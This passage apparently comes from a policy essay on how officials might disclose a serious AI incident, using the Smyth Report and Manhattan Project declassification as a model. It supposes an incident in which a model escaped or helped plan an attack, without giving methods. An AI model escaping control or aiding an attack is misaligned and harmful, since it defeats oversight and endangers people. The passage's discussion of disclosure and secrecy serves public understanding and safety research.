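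A report modeled on Smyth's needs far less preparation. One trusted author with access to the secret work could write it in a few months, and a handful of officials could approve it. They could also use it, as Groves used Smyth's, to set an official limit on what former staff could discuss. If nobody had planned anything else, officials would probably turn to such a report after an incident they could not keep secret.

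The public would learn from such a report that a model had escaped or had helped plan an attack, and roughly how. Safety researchers would get less from it, because it would omit the methods and measurements they need. Those would stay classified until someone reviewed them. When the Department of Energy published the 36-volume Manhattan Project history, reviewers had to go line by line through tens of thousands of pages, many of them faint carbon copies, according to FAS's *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US*.
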